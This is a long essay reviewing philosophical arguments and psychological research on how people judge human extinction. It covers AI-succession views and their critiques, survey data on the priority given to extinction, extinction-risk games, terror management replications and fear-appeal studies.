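Some people think that extinction would be acceptable if AI took humanity's place, because they don't believe human biology is what makes humanity valuable. The blog post *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* asks why it should matter whether creatures "physiologically compatible with us" are still around in millions of years. If what matters is intelligence, knowledge or happiness, machines might one day have more of it than people do.

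Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is among the best-known defenders of this view. He wrote in 2023, in an introduction to a talk he had recorded for a conference in Shanghai, that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority runs the world and could stop the process, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He also said that people could choose to regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

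Even if Sutton's four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Death is inevitable too, and most people still regret it. The argument that succession would be good therefore depends on the comparison with offspring. Parents accept that their children will replace them, but they would think differently about children who pushed them out of the house. Sutton said in the interview that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. If he means this strictly, even a single country that refused to be replaced would have a strong objection.

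The philosopher Derek Shiller's "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) argues, without relying on inevitability, that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. If engineers could one day design artificial creatures with far better lives than humans, the Earth's resources would do more good supporting those creatures. Shiller concludes that humanity should then arrange its own extinction and leave the planet to them. No one would have to die early, because people could stop having children.

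The argument requires that the successors be conscious. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing would contain no good lives, whatever it achieved, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine feels anything. Replacing humanity is irreversible, so a mistake about this would be permanent. Replacement may also harm existing people more than Shiller suggests. If Scheffler is right, many of them would find their lives emptier without human successors, although some might feel that artificial ones were good enough.

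Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, holds that the reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to reject Shiller's argument if the successors really would be happier. Someone who follows Finneron-Burns can easily reject it, because if nobody loses by not being born, then happy machines that are never built lose nothing either, and there is no need to make room for them. Benatar would have to object to building them, since conscious machines would presumably feel some pain.

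In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that whether people should prevent human extinction often depends on what they mean by humanity, which in turn depends on what they value about humans. Someone who values reasoning above all might count thinking machines as part of humanity, in which case replacing people with them would not be extinction.

Peter Thiel, the technology investor, is sometimes mentioned alongside Sutton because of a *New York Times* interview published in June 2025. The columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said "I don't know", and remarked that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said "Yes". He added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems", and described the transhumanist ideal of turning the natural human body into an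 immortal one. His hesitation was odd, but that ideal is close to the opposite of wanting AI to replace humans.

### Welcoming extinction and denying that it is a further loss

Benatar would welcome an end to births, and Shiller would welcome one if better creatures were ready to take over. May thought human extinction might be an improvement. Finneron-Burns, Lenman, Trisel and Da Silva make a much weaker claim. They think a plague that killed everyone would be a catastrophe for its victims, and deny only that the absence of later generations must make it far worse.

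The two groups disagree about a peaceful decline over several centuries. Benatar would be glad of it, while Trisel would see little reason to hasten or prevent it. They agree much more about a disaster in the next ten years. Benatar thinks death harms people who are already alive, and Finneron-Burns thinks killing them wrongs them, so both have reason to oppose an AI project that might kill everyone. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on prevention would also hold, since it does not depend on future generations.

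A voter could therefore agree with any of these philosophers and still have good reason to worry about extinction in 2036, because her own life is at stake. If she expects extinction then but ranks it below grocery prices as a concern, a belief that humanity's future does not matter cannot fully explain her ranking.

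## How bad and how urgent laypeople think extinction is

Few laypeople share Benatar's wish for humanity to end. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% chose "bad". Most also felt strongly that people should prevent it. These results don't show why they thought extinction would be bad or how much they would give up to prevent it.

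### People who don't mind extinction or would welcome it

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad, or "neither good nor bad". In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, and 21% to 27% said neither.

Of the 579 people in these samples, 42 (7%) said extinction would be good. Some may think, as May does, that other animals might be better off without humans. Others may have answered carelessly or as a joke, as a few people do in most online surveys.

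Many of those who chose "neither" were not firmly indifferent. In the later American sample of 251 people, 66% called extinction bad, but 74% then placed it in the upper half of a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". So at least 19 people rated extinction as quite bad just after declining to call it bad.

Better figures may come from the Oregon Research Institute, which has a US National Science Foundation grant until April 2028 to study public views of extinction. The institute's project, *The End of the World*, will use nationally representative surveys and starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. The project description includes no results yet.

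### Counting deaths or counting the future

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. They used samples of the British public, the American public and Oxford students. Including their first survey, 2,507 people took part. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

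1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

The researchers replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. They then asked everyone who had ranked the outcomes in the order above which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead.

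With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and extinction would cause 1.6 billion more. Anyone who thinks those additional 1.6 billion deaths make a greater difference than the first 6.4 billion must be counting something besides deaths. The researchers say such a person finds extinction "uniquely bad".

Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants answered versions of the question that changed the victims, the harm or the information about the future. The table gives the share for each version.

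| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very long and good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

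These percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in a different order (17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students in the basic version). Some of them may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world. Including everyone who was left out lowers the British figure from 23% to 19%.

### What each version isolates

The zebra version removes sympathy for human victims. Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect people. More participants thought extinction was uniquely bad when asked about zebras than when asked about humans, presumably because people tend to see wild animals as a species to conserve and humans as individuals. But most participants in both countries still thought that killing the first 80% of zebras made the greater difference, so sympathy for other humans can't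 be the only reason people judge the human case this way.

Nobody is killed in the sterilisation version. It clearly raised the share in Britain, but the ten-point rise in the United States could have been chance. Sterilisation also does harm, since many of those affected would have wanted children. The step from nobody to 80% would still harm four times as many people as the step from 80% to everyone.

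These answers fit poorly with Scheffler's conjecture, which implies that much of what people do would lose its point if everyone were sterile. If only 80% were sterile, the remaining 1.6 billion people could still have children, and cancer researchers would still have someone to cure. We would therefore expect a large majority to say that the step from 80% to everyone is the greater one, but fewer than half said so in each country. Scheffler could reply that these participants read only three sentences, whereas he asked his readers to imagine living in an infertile world.

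With the reminder, participants judge the same three catastrophes but are also asked to consider the long-term consequences. They read that humanity could have a long future, even after a catastrophe that kills most people, but has none if everyone dies. In both countries, this roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues concluded that people neglect the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. This is probably right, but the reminder also gives participants information. A participant who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people had good reason to change her answer on learning that it might.

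In the last version, survivors and their descendants live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The share was about 27 points higher than with the reminder in both countries. The better future could have contributed to this rise, but so could two other changes. This version also said that recovery was certain, not just possible, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

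Other evidence suggests that the quality of the future does matter to people. In the survey of 183 Americans, participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse. The correlation was 0.51, which is strong for a survey of opinions. The average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present.

People devoted to reducing existential risk needed little prompting to judge extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues thought this view might be what motivates such people. However, they recruited these participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and similar groups, where Parfit's argument is well known, so many may have learned this view after joining. Only 28 of them answered the basic version of the question.

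In the British and American samples, participants who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, though people who enjoy such puzzles may also be more likely to have come across his argument.

### A long, thin future or a short, crowded one

Someone might want humanity to continue only because more people could then live happy lives. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate this reason from valuing humanity's continuation for its own sake. They asked people to compare a future with a million people alive at any time for 300,000 years to one with a billion alive at any time for 300 years. Both futures contain the same number of people and the same amount of happiness, and participants preferred the longer one.

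This supports Frick's suggestion that people value humanity's survival for its own sake. It is also some evidence that laypeople don't care only about deaths, because everyone in both futures dies eventually. But 300 years is short enough that a participant might reject the shorter future for the sake of her great-grandchildren's grandchildren. A more informative study would test whether people still prefer the longer future when the shorter one lasts 30,000 years.

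### What people think would cause extinction

How people judge extinction probably depends on how they imagine it. Most of the participants whom Coleman and colleagues asked what they were picturing had in mind a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. When the researchers asked why extinction would be bad, two of the three reasons that people endorsed most strongly were not about the victims. These were the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. The third was the pain of those who died.

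In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss (*British public perception of existential risks*, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A year earlier, YouGov had asked Britons to pick up to three causes from a list, so the two sets of answers show what difference a list makes.

| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
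|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while those in the YouGov poll seem to have picked about two on average, so one would expect the 2024 figures to be higher. The figure for nuclear war is lower partly because many people just wrote "war". With those answers included, 75% named war or weapons of mass destruction. The lower figure for AI is harder to explain. Elsey and Moss suggested that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

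These surveys are now out of date on AI. In 2026, 27% of American voters told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely, three times the share of Britons who had named AI in 2024. Some of that gap is due to the differences in country and question, since a voter who wouldn't have thought of AI herself can still say yes when a pollster mentions it.

### How likely, and how likely it would have to be

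Coleman and colleagues ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. The median American put the chance of extinction in the next century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. Around three quarters of participants in each country said at least 1%. These estimates are close to those of specialists, whose median was 6% in a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk that Coleman and colleagues cite.

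The exact figures deserve little weight. Elsey and Moss report that in an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI alone was about 15%. The chance of extinction from AI cannot be higher than the chance from all causes together, so either the samples were very different or people's estimates depend heavily on what the question brings to mind. In another study cited by Coleman and colleagues, only 3.1% of participants expected human extinction within 100 years.

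The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, and most respondents in both countries set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

A threshold of 30% is not necessarily irrational, although even a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million deaths in expectation. A sensible priority depends on how far governments could reduce the risk and at what cost, and the question included neither.

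The threshold might explain why most Americans don't rank extinction first. It is a much less plausible explanation for why voters in The Argument's poll who think extinction is likely still rank other issues higher. "Likely" normally means more than 50%, which is well above the median threshold, though those voters may have been thinking of a much later date.

### Where extinction ranks

Whether people rank extinction first also depends on how they are asked to compare it with other problems. In the 2022 American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when asked how high the risk would have to be to deserve that priority, 71% of the same people gave a level above their own estimate, which implies that it should not be the highest priority. At least 34% must therefore have given both answers.

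In 2024 the researchers asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, with 1 as the most important. The average ranks were:

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Health care | 2.6 |
| Poverty | 2.8 |
| Education | 3.5 |
| Homelessness | 4.2 |
| Law and order | 5.1 |
| Human extinction | 5.3 |
| Transportation | 5.9 |
| Car crashes | 6.7 |

People disagreed widely about where to rank extinction. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7, the largest for any issue. Random ranking would have produced 2.3, so many people must have put extinction at or near the top, many others at or near the bottom, and few near the middle, where its average rank lies.

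The median American in the 2022 sample thought that 2% of the world's income is spent on reducing extinction risks and that 11% should be, so a wish to spend little does not explain the low rank. At a world income of roughly $100 trillion, 11% is about $11 trillion a year, more than 25 times what Shulman and Thornley's package would cost over a decade. Respondents did not have to say what other spending, such as on hospitals or schools, should be cut to pay for this.

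In the same sample, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In the 2024 sample, people rated how much different groups could do on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Most people seem not to believe that they themselves can help, but that should not stop them from wanting politicians to act.

### Two attempts to change the ranking

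Coleman and colleagues then tested whether reasoning about the size of the risk would raise its priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. They then answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone on Earth. The other half answered only the second question.

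The comparison was meant to make people notice how much larger the loss would be. Someone who counts expected deaths and sets the threshold for the city at 40% should set the threshold for the world at 0.005%, because the world has about 8,000 times as many people. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, which is still far above 0.005%.

All participants then said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five other causes: health care, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly favour the other cause) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). Participants who were asked the city question had set a lower threshold for treating extinction as the top priority, but they gave it about the same priority here as the other participants did. Their average was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for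 the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the other experiment, some of the 568 American participants took a 10- to 15-minute course on expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people, so preparing for it was worth the cost. The trainees got feedback on three practice problems, and 85% solved at least two. The researchers then told them to use the method in the rest of the survey.

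The training had almost no effect on the threshold (20% with training, 22% without) or on average priorities (−0.69 with, −0.68 without). But it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, perhaps because people who had just practised estimating probabilities were less ready to write down a large number. As a result, the share of people whose threshold was above their estimate rose from 61% to 77%, whereas the researchers had expected the training to reduce it.

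Two control groups that used the same scale and the same five causes gave different results, which is a reason to doubt Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be "relatively fixed". The control group in the city experiment leaned towards preventing extinction (+0.54), while the one in the training experiment two months later leaned towards the other causes (−0.68). This gap of 1.2 points is about 12 times the effect of the city question. The order of the questions may explain it, since people in the city experiment set their priorities straight after imagining the death of everyone on Earth, whereas those in the training experiment had first estimated how likely extinction was.

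Both arguments also dealt only with how many people would die and how to weigh a small chance of those deaths, not with future generations or what a government could do to reduce the risk. Their failure doesn't show that other arguments would fail too. The researchers point out that people may think it more important to relieve suffering now.

### Games in which players can lose everything

Survey answers have no financial consequences, so some psychologists have studied decisions about extinction with real money. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment in which participants earned a bonus over 100 rounds. Each round carried a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of "extinction", which wiped out the bonus and prevented any further earnings. Each £0.02 a participant spent halved the risk in that round.

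Suppose a player has £1 at stake, counting her bonus so far and what she can still expect to earn. At a 10% risk, her first 2p saves her 5p on average and her next 2p saves 2.5p, but a third payment would save only 1.25p, so she should spend 4p. She should spend 2p at a 5% risk and nothing at 2.5%. If she never spent anything and the three risks came up equally often, she would have about a 0.2% chance of surviving all 100 rounds.

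Participants spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and went extinct more often than players following the best strategy would have. A simple explanation is that they spent similar amounts whatever the risk.

Other results reflect better on laypeople's judgement. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) had 157 people choose 100 times between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning 1p, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of extinction. In one version, players who went extinct kept what they had already won, so the best strategy was to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble, when they had fewer future winnings to lose. Players took more risks towards the end, but the change was much less sharp than the best strategy required.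 In the other version, extinction also wiped out past winnings, and players' choices were very close to the best strategy.

*Decision making under extinction risk*, a longer set of experiments with the same game, found that players generally used sensible strategies but made some consistent mistakes. They took risks to win back losses, and gave too little weight to how much was at stake and to what they could earn by surviving. Neglecting future earnings resembles neglecting humanity's future in Parfit's question, although the games provide no direct evidence that the two have the same cause.

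Such games can show whether people understand a danger that ends all later opportunities, because researchers can compare players' choices with the best strategy. But they cannot measure how much people want to survive, since a player who goes extinct loses perhaps a pound. In the game run by Maier and colleagues, players who went extinct had to sit through the remaining rounds beside a picture of a mushroom cloud, so they could regret their choices, which nobody could do after a real extinction. Players also know the exact odds and risk only their own money, while voters know neither the odds nor what a policy will achieve, and their choices affect everyone. The *Stage 1 Registered Report* on collective decisions under extinction risk plans to have people play in groups, to distinguish poor understanding of the risk from failure to cooperate.

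People can also make mistakes when survival is the only goal. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks so as to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. In a case with two risks, if humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other, raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the increase is much larger. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Because participants were given the goal, the study tests their skill at achieving it and doesn't measure how much they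 cared about survival.

### A settled view, or one that the question creates

The answers to Parfit's question could mean that most people have a stable view that the deaths themselves matter most. In the basic version, only a minority of the British, American and Oxford samples found extinction uniquely bad. Even after the reminder, 61% of the Americans thought that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. They may have considered the long-term future and decided, like Finneron-Burns, that people who never exist lose nothing.

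The large effect of the very good future is compatible with this reading. A person can have a settled view that humanity's future matters only if people's lives will be good, which will lead her to give different answers about different futures. If a researcher tells her that war and depression will disappear, she should take that into account.

The effect of the reminder is harder to reconcile with a settled view. Almost everyone knows that the dead can't have descendants, yet a few sentences saying so doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Information about recovery can explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert concluded that laypeople's views on how bad extinction is may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about the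 question.

The answers about priority look even less settled. At least a third of one American sample said that extinction should be the highest priority but set a threshold implying that it should not. A short lesson in arithmetic more than halved the median estimate of the risk. Many people had probably never worked out their priorities from a probability, which would explain why lowering their thresholds left those priorities unchanged.

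The second reading fits most of this evidence better, but it has limits. Most people in every sample said that extinction would be bad, and probably no reminder would make them indifferent to billions of deaths. But they seem not to have decided how much worse the loss of later generations makes it, or how to compare a small chance of extinction with homelessness that already exists. Schubert and colleagues gave each version of their question to different people, so their results show how wording changes a group's answers. To find out whether individuals hold a stable view, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question again some weeks later.

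## Does fear of death move people to act or to turn away?

If most people have never decided how bad extinction would be, fear may be part of the reason. The thought of everyone dying is unpleasant, so people may push it away before asking what a government could do to reduce the risk. But fear also makes people fit smoke alarms and get vaccinated. Psychologists have evidence on both tendencies, though nearly all of it concerns a person's own death or illness.

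### Keeping death out of mind

In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the American anthropologist Ernest Becker made the most ambitious case that fear of death makes people turn away. He thought nobody could function while constantly aware that they will die, so people attach themselves to something that will outlast them. A believer expects heaven, a soldier dies for a country that will survive him, and a scholar hopes her work will still be read. On this account, culture exists largely to hold off the fear of death, and people fight bitterly over religion and nationality because a rival culture threatens that protection.

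In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could see what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing. It helped people get past the dying and out of the city, but in some it lasted for years. He later argued that people who had never experienced an atomic bombing were numb in a milder way, which let them read about thousands of warheads and then go to work.

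Lifton also thought extinction was harder to face than an ordinary death. People console themselves with what he called symbolic immortality, the belief that they will live on through their children, their work or their faith. A war that killed everyone would leave no children and nobody to remember the work.

American surveys from the Cold War partly fit his description. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed them in 1987 and found that the typical person did not expect to survive a nuclear war and favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, yet seldom worried about the subject and did nothing about it. Such a person may be numb, or may just have more immediate worries, such as a sick child or a mortgage. Numbing is hard to test because if frightened people and calm people both count as evidence for hidden fear, no survey could count against it.

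The psychologist Paul Slovic uses "psychic numbing" to mean that people's feelings fail to grow with the number of victims. This need not involve fear. In an experiment he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, people gave about twice as much to one named hungry girl as they did after reading statistics about millions. A larger replication in 2023 found no such difference. People surely don't feel eight billion times as strongly about eight billion deaths as about one, but that alone does not show that they are turning away.

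### Two essays about America

In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon made Becker's idea testable. According to their terror management theory, people manage the fear of death by defending their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. Their paper *Tales from the Crypt* lists three things people need to stay calm: shared beliefs that make the world seem stable and meaningful, standards for judging their own value, and a promise of safety or of transcending death if they meet those standards.

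The theory distinguishes two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they suppress the thought or tell themselves that the danger doesn't apply to them. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the example of switching off a news report about the pandemic's death toll. A few minutes later, when the thought has left their awareness but could easily return, people defend their worldview and self-esteem, even though neither has any logical connection with dying. Switching off the news is much closer to what might keep voters from thinking about extinction, but most of the experiments measure defence of a worldview.

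The best-known version is the first study in a 1994 paper by Greenberg and colleagues. American participants wrote about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused and about what would happen to them as they physically died. A control group wrote about watching television. In the standard procedure, participants then spend a few minutes on an unrelated task so that they stop consciously thinking about death. Next, they read an essay that praised the United States and one that attacked it, and rated both authors. Both groups could be expected to prefer the author who praised the country, so the researchers compared the strength of that preference and found it was stronger among people who had written about death.

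In a 1989 experiment, American judges who had answered questions about death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, while other judges set an average of $50. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of .35 between death reminders and people's reactions.

If this is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone might make people defend what they already believe in instead of considering the danger. A patriot, for example, might become more eager for her country to build the technology first. Some advice on messages about AI assumes that people will react this way. But the theory also predicts more action from people whose beliefs already call for it. An environmentalist reminded of death should become more committed to environmentalism, and someone whose group already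 campaigns against AI should campaign harder.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed. The team chose the 1994 experiment because they expected it to replicate. Of 21 American laboratories, about half designed their own version from the published article, and the rest followed a procedure the team had developed with several of the original researchers and other experts. After exclusions, the main results cover 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. Neither approach reproduced the effect, so the team could not say whether advice helps.

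The average difference between people who wrote about death and people who wrote about television was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. This interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one nearly as large as the older literature reported.

Supporters of the theory raised two objections. The first was about timing. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, and in *Many Labs 4*, an earlier account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) acknowledge that at least one original author would not have run the study around Donald Trump's election. Perhaps Americans were arguing so much about their country that winter that a writing exercise could have little further effect. Second, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski argued that the team had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with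 fewer than 40 people in each group. When they left those laboratories out, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, analysed the data under 45 sets of exclusions to see how much the result depended on such choices. All but two gave evidence against an effect. The two exceptions favoured an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7, and each used less than half of the data. With 2,211 participants included, the results were about ten times as likely if death reminders did nothing as if they had the same positive effect everywhere. The strictest of the exclusions that Chatard and his colleagues preferred kept only 225 people, too few to establish whether there was an effect.

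These ratios depend on the size of the effect that the alternative hypothesis predicts. Hoogeveen and colleagues expected a small-to-medium effect. When they assumed a smaller one, the evidence against it was weaker, because a tiny effect is hard to distinguish from none.

The failures to replicate also extend beyond one American election. *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* reports two laboratory studies and a much larger third with 1,356 people, using essays that a pretest had shown to confirm or challenge the views of students at a German university. None of the three found a significant effect, and their average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two further failures, with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online.

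Treger and colleagues ran five studies meant to extend the theory rather than test it, and none found the basic effect. One study also asked about "the end of the world", in which all humanity ceases to exist. The researchers expected this to make people defend their worldview about as much as thoughts of their own death would. Neither produced a reliable defence, so the study could not show that extinction works in the same way.

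### How large the effect could be

A few failed studies might not outweigh hundreds of successful ones, so Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies of death reminders, using several methods to correct for journals' preference for positive results. The methods often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies detected real effects, but that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to follow expert guidance strictly and to assume a correlation of .18, about half the figure from 2010.

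A correlation of .18 means that the reminder accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. On a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of two points, the reminder would move the average answer by about 0.7 points. The next table converts each estimate into the chance that a randomly chosen person who wrote about death reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen person who did not, assuming that answers in each group follow a normal distribution.

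| Estimate | Difference in standard deviations | Chance of a stronger reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 277 experiments, 2010 (r = .35) | 0.75 | 70% |
| Chen and colleagues' planning figure (r = .18) | 0.37 | 60% |
| German studies combined | 0.09 | 53% |
| Many Labs 4 | 0.07 | 52% |
| No effect | 0 | 50% |

An effect of this size is also very hard to detect in a small experiment. Past studies had about 28 people in each group. If the true correlation is .18, an experiment of that size has a little over a 25% chance of a significant result. The result will be significant only if random variation inflates the difference between the groups to about one and a half times its real size, so a journal that publishes mainly significant results will publish mainly exaggerated ones. With 200 people in each group, as Chen and colleagues recommend, the chance of a significant result rises to about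 95%.

Even .18 looks high for the experiment with the two essays. It corresponds to 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice the upper end of the interval in Many Labs 4. It could still be about right for some other experiments, because the theory's supporters have tested the effects of death reminders on many things, from voting to military service. But *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of one promising group of experiments, offers little support for this. These experiments tested whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34, but estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

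The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack is more critical. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*, he used the same collection of studies to estimate that only 11% of all the tests researchers had run, published or not, would have given a significant result, with an interval of 5% to 21%. Because that interval includes 5%, the rate expected by chance if death reminders had no effect, he concluded that the positive findings could all be false. He did find 15 results too strong for chance to explain, but warned that errors or fraud could also have produced them.

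Chen and colleagues ask whether the literature contains any real effects, but Schimmack questions whether anyone can identify them. His objection is strong, because a campaigner who wants to know how a voter will react to being reminded that she will die learns little from knowing that some unidentified studies were probably right.

### Whether people suppress thoughts of death

One part of the theory has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing about death makes death-related words come to mind more easily. They had 3,447 students, in 22 laboratories across 11 countries, write about either their own death or dental pain. Some students then read an article about a renovated hotel before doing a word puzzle, while others went straight to the puzzle. In one version, students filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six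 of which could be completed as death-related words. For example, COFF_ _ could become "coffee" or "coffin".

Students who wrote about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words on this puzzle than students who wrote about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people. On another puzzle, where they made words from a set of letters, the difference was 0.06. Both differences are statistically significant but very small. The study did not test whether the extra words led anyone to defend a worldview. The researchers also point out that writing about almost any subject can make people think of it, so the result doesn't show that death is special.

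The effect of the hotel article is more informative. If people first suppress thoughts of death, and the thoughts return when they stop, students should have produced more death-related words after the delay. They produced fewer, by 0.2 on the puzzle with missing letters and 0.11 on the other. The thought of death seems to have faded as any other thought might.

This result counts against a rapid and automatic suppression of thoughts of death, at least among students. The researchers collected the data over about a year from spring 2020, when the pandemic may have put death on everyone's mind, including those who wrote about their teeth. The result also tells us little about avoidance over months or years, such as never opening letters from the hospital, which may not affect how someone completes COFF_ _.

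### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal tries to change people's behaviour by stressing a threat to them. Early research suggested that strong fear appeals fail. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on tooth decay. Students who heard the mildest lecture changed their habits most, and those whose lecture included the most alarming pictures of diseased mouths changed them least.

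In a 1965 study, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students a booklet about tetanus that urged them to get a free injection. Only about 3% of those who just read the booklet got the injection. Among students who also received a campus map with the health centre marked and suggestions for fitting a visit into their week, about 28% did. The students already knew where the health centre was, so the map presumably helped mainly by getting worried students to plan a visit.

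In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte combined such findings in the extended parallel process model, which describes how someone reacts to a frightening message:

1. She judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If it worries her, she judges whether the recommended action would work and whether she is capable of taking it. These two beliefs make up efficacy.
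3. If her sense of efficacy is strong enough, she tries to control the danger by acting.
4. If it is too weak, she tries to control her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the person who raised it.

The model therefore allows for the avoidance that Becker and Lifton described, but only when people see no effective way to avoid the danger. It predicts that a smoker who reads a leaflet about the danger to her lungs will try to quit if she thinks she can, but may throw the leaflet away and keep smoking if six failed attempts have convinced her that she can't.

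A 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. Messages that aroused more fear had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. The effect was 0.43 when the message said that people could do something about the threat and 0.21 when it didn't. In the terms of the table above, these two effects correspond to chances of about 62% and 56%. Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people need to take only once, such as a screening test, than for those they need to repeat, such as dieting.

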